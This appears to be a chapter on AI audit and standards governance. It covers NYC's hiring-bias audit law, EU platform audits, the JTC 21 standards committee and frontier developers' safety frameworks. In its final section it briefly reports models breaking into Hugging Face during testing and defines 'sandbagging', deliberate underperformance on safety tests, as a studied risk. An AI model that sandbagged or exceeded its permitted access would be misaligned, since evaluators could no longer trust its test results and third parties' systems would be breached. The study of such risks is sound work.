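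In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) examined the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Firms that sold audits argued for independent auditors. Civil society groups asked the city to delete the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the wording.

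In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students trained by Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for audits and notices as a diligent job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

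The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document, so the study doesn't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its software. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have had an audit and kept it private. It might also have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students never found. Some of these are violations and others are legal, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City, which may be the clearest effect of the law on anyone's conduct.

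The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent retail or warehouse work, where employers get more applicants and have more reason to automate hiring.

Some evidence suggests that employers hid bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many and perhaps most tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Auditors have an interest in saying so because some also sell the repairs, but they had seen unpublished results that the researchers had not.

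### What the published audits contained

Low ratios appear more common in a larger collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Much of the contrast with the nine low ratios in the Cornell study comes from counting audits rather than ratios. An audit with 23 ratios counts toward the 53 percent even if only one is low, and small groups produce some low ratios by chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

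The more serious problem is poor data. Auditors are supposed to use records of real candidates but may use "test data" when there are too few. About 16 percent of the reports did. In one, the candidates' scores came from a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores tend to give every group a similar selection rate, so auditing them reveals nothing about the software.

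The rules also allow auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same product. The researchers found identical results in reports posted by different companies, and sometimes within a single report. DCI Consulting Group had produced all of these reports, and all but one concerned tools from HireVue. The reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying analysis. Pooling provides larger samples, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little from a pooled report about hiring at that company.

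Missing answers about race and sex matter most. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. The auditor has to report how many there are but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose that 50 more applicants joined the 200 men and 150 women in the earlier example but did not give their sex. The audit would still report an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, whatever the software did with those 50. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would actually be 45 out of 200, or 22.5 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.56. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 95 out of 200 and the ratio 1.19.

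Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits. If the software selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unclassified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Given these ranges, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about the missing applicants, which the published audits don't help a reader check.

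No ratio can exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator.

### What the auditors sold

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts between July and December 2023, the first months of the law. They found four kinds of work being done in connection with it. Some people helped companies prepare their data and records for an audit. Others calculated the ratios and wrote the report. A third group advised clients on how to reduce the bias they found, and a fourth certified that someone else's audit had followed a proper method. Many firms did more than one of these. Two interviewees said that advice on responsible AI paid better than the audits. The law specified how to measure bias but not how to reduce it, so auditors were free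 to sell their own remedies.

The auditors interviewed disagreed on whether an auditor should also sell advice to the clients it audits. The law requires only that the auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the product. One interviewee said that working closely with clients on their data made the later audit better, which is probably true. Others thought that advising a client disqualified a firm from auditing it, and two of them avoided calling themselves auditors for this reason. Two interviewees cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the post-Enron law that restricts financial auditors from selling such advice to the companies they audit. Some employers had even let one of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it was independent of the hiring department.

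Auditors had trouble getting data. The city required employers to get audits, but vendors usually held the records and had no obligation to the city. Some clients had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept the auditor out. Others had never recorded their applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors to guess at race or sex, but some inferred them from names. One client without data on sex proposed assuming that half its applicants were women because half the national population is. The auditor who described clients passing through "the stages of grief" said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave "stellar results".

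Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules specify what an auditor must report but leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For example, an auditor may exclude certain periods of historical data as long as the report discloses this.

The calculation needs very little expertise, and the consultancy Eticas built software to do it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino 2025), written by two Eticas staff, describes the tool and discusses weaknesses in the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. Once the law reduced "bias" to a ratio, anyone with a spreadsheet could calculate it, and auditors who wanted to remain experts had to explain why the ratio was not enough. This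 argument served their interests, but the 116 audits suggest that they were right.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but a candidate who never receives a notice has no reason to complain. Wright and colleagues noted that the law gave the department no power to look for violations and gave candidates no right to sue.

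The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies from the Cornell and ACLU lists and found 17 potential violations that the city had missed. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, adds that the department had found one problem among the 32, had received two complaints in two years, and had correctly routed only three of 12 test calls from the Comptroller's staff. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective".

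All three accounts come from businesses that gain when employers worry about enforcement, and DCI is one of the law's busiest auditors. Their interest doesn't make the Comptroller's figures wrong, but the 32 companies were not a random sample, so the result of 17 out of 32 can't be generalized to all employers. The word "potential" is also important, because the Comptroller also had to work with a law that lets employers decide whether it covers them. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

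The federal standards behind the ratio are weakening. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the workforce reports from which New York's law takes its race and sex categories. The agency also plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to the employment law firm Ogletree, with final action projected for November 2026. New York could still require the same calculation, but employers would worry less about a ratio of 0.75 if no federal agency treated 0.8 as a warning line. Illinois has taken a more direct approach, with amendments in force since January 2026 that prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

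### Audits of very large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires a much broader assessment than New York's law, which covered a narrow question and specified the calculations. The Act's heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must identify, analyse, assess and then reduce "any systemic risk" that arises from their services, under four headings: illegal content, fundamental rights, democratic processes, and other harms such as those to public health. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that since 2024 they have also needed a yearly audit by an independent third party. The platform chooses and pays the auditor.

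Audits under the European law were more attractive to large firms than New York's bias audits. Groves and colleagues observed that management consultancies offering the European audits were not doing any in New York, where the typical job was small and the clients were reluctant. In Europe, the clients were some of the richest companies in the world, and the audit covered most of their duties under the Act. EY audited Meta's and Google's services in the first round of audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Specialists also did some of the European work. Holistic AI, one of the two leading bias auditors in New York along with DCI, audited Wikipedia.

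The European Commission's rules for these audits, adopted in 2023, require "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. It is enough for the auditor to state positively that the platform complied in all material respects. Under the weaker alternative, "limited assurance", the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. The auditor's opinion under the Act can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not examine some element or form an opinion on it, the report has to explain why. Such a gap does not show that the platform complied or that it broke the law.

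Reasonable assurance is easiest to reach where the duty is concrete. An auditor can sample removed posts to check whether the platform explained its decisions to the users who wrote them. The duty to assess foreseeable effects on democratic processes is far harder to audit. Such effects have no accepted unit and no legal limit, so an auditor who needs evidence will look for a dated risk assessment, a documented method, a list of the experts the platform consulted and minutes of the meeting that approved the assessment. Power had seen financial auditors rely on records of procedure in the same way. These records can all be in order whatever effect the platform's recommendations have on an election.

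Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted something like this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), before the first reports appeared. They studied the Digital Services Act, Britain's Online Safety Act, companies' consultation responses and the services that audit firms advertised. Academic researchers had spent years developing ways to audit algorithms, but the laws that now required audits would also determine whose audits counted, and those laws favoured organisations that could take on a large contract at short notice. Terzis and colleagues warned that the researchers' ambitious methods may end up "crashed by the standardising grip of traditional auditors", or diluted by subcontracting, tight timetables and the firms' many other lines of business.

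New York's published reports are a partial test, and they confirm that a legal mandate favours a standard product, since different employers posted the same figures for the same tool. But specialist firms produced that product, with none of the large consultancies involved, because the law defined it and their clients wanted nothing more. This suggests that Terzis and colleagues put rather too much weight on the habits of traditional auditors. Some of the reports also went well beyond the required table by examining how the employer governed its software, so a minimum standard did not stop auditors from doing more when a client would pay for it.

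The comparison is limited because New York prescribed its metric from the start, whereas the European duties leave the method open and so give auditors more freedom to narrow them. The regulator again influenced the form of the European reports, by providing a template with a separate conclusion for each obligation. This format makes the reports easier to compare, but it suits a duty with a yes-or-no answer better than one about the health of public debate.

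The Act also lets "vetted researchers" from research organisations obtain platform data to study systemic risks, and their questions don't have to fit an auditor's template. If Terzis and colleagues are right about the commercial audits, these researchers are the most likely to find what the audits miss. But they can study one risk in depth and have no duty to examine every risk each year.

### The case for fixed criteria

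Some auditors welcome standardisation. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Most of them work at BABL AI, which produced 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they know the trade's problems and stand to profit if their framework is adopted.

In a criterion audit, an independent external auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or another set of norms. The auditor first breaks the requirements down into conditions that evidence can show are met or unmet. Lam and colleagues insist that the criteria be public, that the audit measure compliance with a particular set of norms, that auditors have standard training and accreditation, and that at least part of the result be published. The audit ends in a definite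 outcome, such as a pass or a fail. They contrast this with a risk assessment, which produces a list of possible harms and leaves readers to interpret it.

The proposal would fix several faults in New York. The audit with random scores would have failed a criterion that test data must resemble real applicants. Another criterion could set the proportion of missing answers above which no ratio counts as evidence. If the criteria were public, readers could see what the auditor had not examined, which would narrow the expectation gap. Auditors would also benefit, because they risk liability for false assurance and each must now decide alone what a competent audit involves.

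The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests the company has already done. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on verification, which is cheaper when the company has an internal audit team. They also argue that people who run the tests may lack the distance to judge them impartially, but admit that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. The evidence from Gujarat supports repeating at least some of the tests, because an auditor who reads only the company's documents depends on the company's account of what it tested.

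Local Law 144 sets no limit on the ratio that companies must calculate. A criterion audit can establish that a company calculated it properly, but however clear the criteria are, a tool that advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women can still pass. Under the Digital Services Act, someone would first have to decide what evidence would show that a platform had assessed its effect on elections well enough, and the firms with the most audit contracts would be well placed to propose an answer.

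Passing an audit also means little unless somebody checks the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed anyone.

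## Standards committees and the management-system certificate, 2021–2026

New York's officials wrote their own audit criteria, including the formula. Legislators often leave such details to a standards organisation, usually a private body in which companies and other interested parties negotiate technical documents. The European Union did this with the AI Act, its general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Under the Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, has to manage risk, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. A committee of engineers, consultants, academics and campaigners had to work out what these requirements mean in practice.

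### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Standards published by a committee are voluntary, but *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes how they can become hard to refuse when a large buyer insists on them or a government writes them into law. The World Trade Organization also obliges its members to base technical rules on international standards whenever possible. Most of those standards come from two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology.

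Under a procedure the EU has used since 1985, the European Commission asks European standards organisations to write a "harmonised standard" for a particular law. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities then presume that any company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. A company may prove its compliance some other way, but it would have to work from the text of the AI Act, which says that the risk left over after precautions must be "acceptable" but not how much risk is acceptable. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

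Companies have good reason to want to help draft standards. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five industries, including chemicals and steel, in the US and four European countries. Ninety-three percent of the European respondents agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 percent of the Americans.

The researchers attribute the difference to how ISO and IEC work. A draft passes through five stages of increasing detail, and the committee can't reopen a settled point unless members reject the whole draft. "Consensus" means that no national body maintains an objection on technical grounds. A company therefore needs to hear about a project early, and its country needs to take a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body, which passes news down to firms and combines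 their views. The US has several hundred competing organisations, which treat such news as a commercial asset. Büthe and Mattli's book *The New Global Rulers* finds the reverse in financial reporting, where American institutions are better organised and American interests tend to win. They summarised the book for The Regulatory Review in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011).

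Once a standard is in use, people stop noticing the choices in it. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not inherently bad, but they call it an ethical choice and want to make it visible again. The definition of "risk" in AI standards is a good example of such a choice.

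### Three meanings of "risk"

Three sets of documents have had the most influence on how organisations are expected to manage AI risk.

| | NIST framework (US) | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff of a government agency, after public comment | Experts from national standards bodies, in an ISO/IEC subcommittee called SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies and other groups, in a committee called JTC 21 |
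| Who decides | The agency | National bodies, with one vote each | National bodies vote, then the Commission decides on legal effect |
| Cost of taking part | Commenting is free | Often a fee to the national body, plus travel and staff time | Often a fee to the national body, plus travel and staff time |
| Meaning of "risk" | How likely an event is, combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | How likely a harm is, combined with its severity (from the Act itself) |

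The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Since no outside body votes on the text, the government can have it rewritten. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is under way. Companies can still study whether their models spread falsehoods, but the framework will no longer prompt them to do so under the name "misinformation". The White House order is public and dated, whereas Bowker and Star had to search archives to find out how categories disappeared.

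ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, meaning that it covers how an organisation runs its processes, and it applies to any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI. It defines risk very broadly. For the contractor that built the imaginary welfare chatbot, losing the next state contract is a risk, and so is wrongly telling a family that it can't get food assistance. The standard requires the contractor to assess the consequences for individuals and society, so it can't ignore the family. But the contractor's managers set the scale for comparing the two risks and decide which risks to accept. The AI Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a lost contract is not a risk under the Act.

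Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the European standards. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and in May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice. Harmonised standards had previously dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights.

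### Getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Certifying a management system involves much the same steps whatever the subject. The chatbot contractor might want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because the next state on its list asks bidders for one.

The contractor first chooses the scope, which includes its chatbots for public agencies and leaves out a product that screens job applicants. Its managers then write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on the public, and decide how much risk to accept, in this case a ceiling of 5 percent wrong answers overall. The standard has an annex of 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, testing and event logs. The contractor records which controls it uses and why it has left out the others. It runs the system for some months, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results.

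The outside certifier then audits the contractor in two stages. In the first, it reads the documents and judges whether the contractor is ready. In the second, it interviews staff and samples records to check whether the contractor does what its documents describe. The auditor might pick ten updates to the policy folder and ask who approved each, then ask for the latest test report and find an error rate of 4 percent, below the ceiling of 5 percent. The contractor must correct any serious failure to meet the standard before the certifier will issue a certificate, and must have a plan to correct any minor one. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue it. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

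The certifier never has to ask the chatbot a question. The 8 percent error rate in Spanish appears in the records only if the contractor breaks down its results by language. A good auditor might well ask why the assessment of effects on the public leaves out Spanish speakers, and could refuse to continue until the assessment covered them. The contractor could then add a page about Spanish speakers, explain why it accepts 8 percent, and get its certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum error rate. The contractor could also replace the language model a month later and keep the certificate, if it followed its own procedure for changes.

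Auditing an organisation's processes has some merit. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into industrial disasters to argue that safety depends on the whole organisation around a technology. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Boeing persuaded regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe by pointing to its record on a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in key ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, testing only the chatbot's language model would miss the outdated file in the policy folder, which a process auditor has a fair chance of finding.

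But Kroll and colleagues are just as critical of organisations that follow risk-management procedures for their own sake. They describe a healthcare model whose developers were worried about bias but still used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers could have had excellent records of their concern about bias. Comparing the failures of certified companies with those of similar uncertified companies would help show whether certificates make AI safer.

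### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An auditor who has worked on other management systems may know very little about machine learning. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must show that its audit teams understand AI systems, how organisations develop and use them, and how they can affect people, as well as how to audit.

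The general standard sets the main rules on independence. A certifier may not sell advice on setting up management systems or carry out a client's internal audits. An auditor who has advised a client must normally wait two years before auditing it. These rules are stricter than New York's Local Law 144, under which many firms both advised and audited. But the client still chooses and pays its certifier, as plants in Gujarat normally did.

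The rules also depend on somebody enforcing them. National accreditation bodies assess certifiers against both standards, but a company can sell certificates without being accredited, so buyers have to know to check for accreditation.

The BSI group certifies companies and sells training, and BSI is also Britain's national standards body. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) introduced a new European standard by showing customers which of the AI Act's requirements ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet. The comparison is useful, but it also gives holders of the older certificate a reason to buy more. When BSI launched its standard for AI auditing, AlixPartners, a consultancy, welcomed it but warned that treating certification as a proxy for safety risked "creating a false sense of security". AlixPartners recommended continuous monitoring and controls built into a company's culture. It sells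 risk advice, but the chatbot example suggests that its warning is sound.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others described as members in posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. Deloitte and EY each had several representatives, who did not have to declare publicly which clients they were working for.

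The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete, since the Commission puts the number of experts above 200, and that it couldn't confirm every person's membership. The list may also overrepresent consultants, who have more to gain than civil servants from advertising a committee seat online, although the Observatory sees no reason to expect such bias. Some national committees avoid this problem by publishing their membership, and their makeup is similar. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society holds 4 percent of the seats in France and two of 89 in Britain.

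The European Commission gave a different figure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey JTC 21 had run among its own experts from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The Commission gave no breakdown. Both counts could be roughly right, depending on how each classified consultants. If the Observatory had not grouped the 24 consultants with industry, industry's share would have been 38 percent instead of 55. A self-employed consultant filling in the JTC 21 survey could truthfully have ticked "independent".

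Seats are a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about 20 people keep up with the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to voice much the same opinion, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

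Multinationals complicate Büthe and Mattli's theory. They were right that early involvement and a single position bring influence, but they expected those advantages to go to well-organised countries. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office, and so bring a single position to several delegations at once. Under the rules, the head of a delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee. A Microsoft employee therefore cannot cast a country's vote as Microsoft would like, but can still help to form that country's position.

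Civil society groups have more trouble taking part. EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, a right to participate and some public money, but no vote. The European Trade Union Confederation gets about €366,000 a year for all its standards work. One non-profit participant told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. At the international level, where much of the early drafting happens, the four organisations have no automatic right to attend. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that most of the experts it consulted thought prohibitive barriers kept civil society from participating meaningfully, even though the Commission had asked for expertise in fundamental rights.

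The groups that do get in take an active part in the work. Small Business Standards, one of the four, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since 2023, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups.

### Expertise, consensus and secrecy

The Commission defends JTC 21 mostly on grounds of expertise. It argues that turning a law into technical specifications takes people who build AI systems, and that private companies are the main users of the standards. The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own advisory groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out every company that provides AI systems. In a statement attached to the reply, CEN and CENELEC point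 out that each draft goes through a public enquiry before national bodies vote on it. They also say they have told the public more about this committee than usual, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The argument from expertise is strong for a question such as what an AI system should record in its logs. It is much weaker for deciding how much worse a system should be allowed to perform for one ethnic group than for another, because an engineer at Microsoft has no special authority on that. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by academics to add a second track for standards on digital services, with the Commission presiding over the drafting. The academics think the present system works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety.

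The public enquiry is also less of a safeguard than it appears. Büthe and Mattli found that people who take part in the technical work have many more chances to influence a standard than those who comment at the enquiry stage. The committee has made all its choices by the time the Official Journal refers to a standard, but the Commission argues that the public has no overriding right to the minutes and working papers before then, because the standard is not yet part of EU law.

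The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press standards bodies for more openness and suggested how.

### The attempt to reuse ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows the companies' power better than a count of their seats. European bodies often adopt international standards unchanged. CENELEC had taken 81 percent of its standards directly from IEC, and CEN had taken 35 percent from ISO. An expert who sat on both the European and international AI committees told the Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to do the same with ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard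 and was also JTC 21's editor for this item. If JTC 21 had adopted the standard, it would have served for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Companies that already had the certificate would have done most of the work needed to comply.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 concerned an organisation and its processes, while the EU AI Act concerned products. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and its idea of risk differed from the Act's. The committee went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing what did not. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work by more than a year and ended in a separate standard, EN 18286.

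The Commission could insist because it alone decides which standards get legal effect. In earlier reviews of standards it had relied on EY, which also has people on JTC 21. For the AI Act it used its own staff, about a dozen of whom reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Because the Commission had both a veto and the staff to use it, a majority on the committee mattered much less.

The companies' early start still gave them some influence. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in autumn 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Of the seven ISO/IEC standards for which the Observatory could identify an editor, six had an editor from a company. EN 18286 is also still a standard for how an organisation runs its processes, because that is what Article 17 requires. Hallensleben conceded that standards organisations' preference for specifying processes "tends to make enforcement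 of an outcome harder".

### One finished standard and a later deadline

By autumn 2025 most of the European standards were badly late. In October, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A smaller group also makes it more important to be one of the drafters.

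CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 first, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The German edition costs at least €149.80 from DIN (2026), Germany's standards body. Other standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went to public enquiry in May 2026 and is forecast to be published in January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, is forecast for May 2027.

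Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring, education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In the preamble to the law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators cite the delayed standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The private standards committee's missed deadlines thus contributed to the postponement. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work to keep it at the international level, but they offered no direct evidence.

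The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would take legal effect around the end of August 2027, leaving companies about three months to apply it. Even a complete set of standards may not settle what an "acceptable" risk is. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the hardest legal and political questions the Act raises. If that is right, a company selling hiring software will still decide for itself how much the software's results may differ between groups, until a regulator or court disagrees.

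## AI developers define frontier and catastrophic risk, 2023–2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published rules for itself in September 2023, while the JTC 21 committee was still at an early stage with its standards for high-risk systems. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to strengthen safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

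Other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, soon copied the format. METR, a non-profit that tests such models, had helped to develop the format. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Most of the policies describe capability levels that would require new safeguards, and eight give conditions for halting development.

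### From a capability to a safeguard

In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI starts with a capability that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It then works out how the harm could occur and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for instance, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

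OpenAI then tests its models for signs that they have reached a threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs protection against theft and, in most cases, against misuse before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

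Most of the ethics principles of the previous decade included no measures for treating risk, so this was an improvement. It has also affected what OpenAI does. In August 2026 the company found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was responding partly to the threshold and partly to an incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level.

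The company that sells the model also chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. In Abbott's terms, each developer claimed full jurisdiction over the dangers of its own product. At first nobody contested this claim strongly, because few outsiders had the access or computing power to do the work.

### Categories that moved

The first and current versions of the three frameworks name different dangers.

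| Developer | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons; models that act and replicate on their own | July 2026: known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | December 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | April 2025, with a rewrite under way since August 2026: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
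| Google DeepMind | May 2024: autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | April 2026: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research together with misalignment |

"Misaligned" here describes a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which are dangers it studies without setting thresholds. They include long-range autonomy, replication, nuclear and radiological threats, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use.

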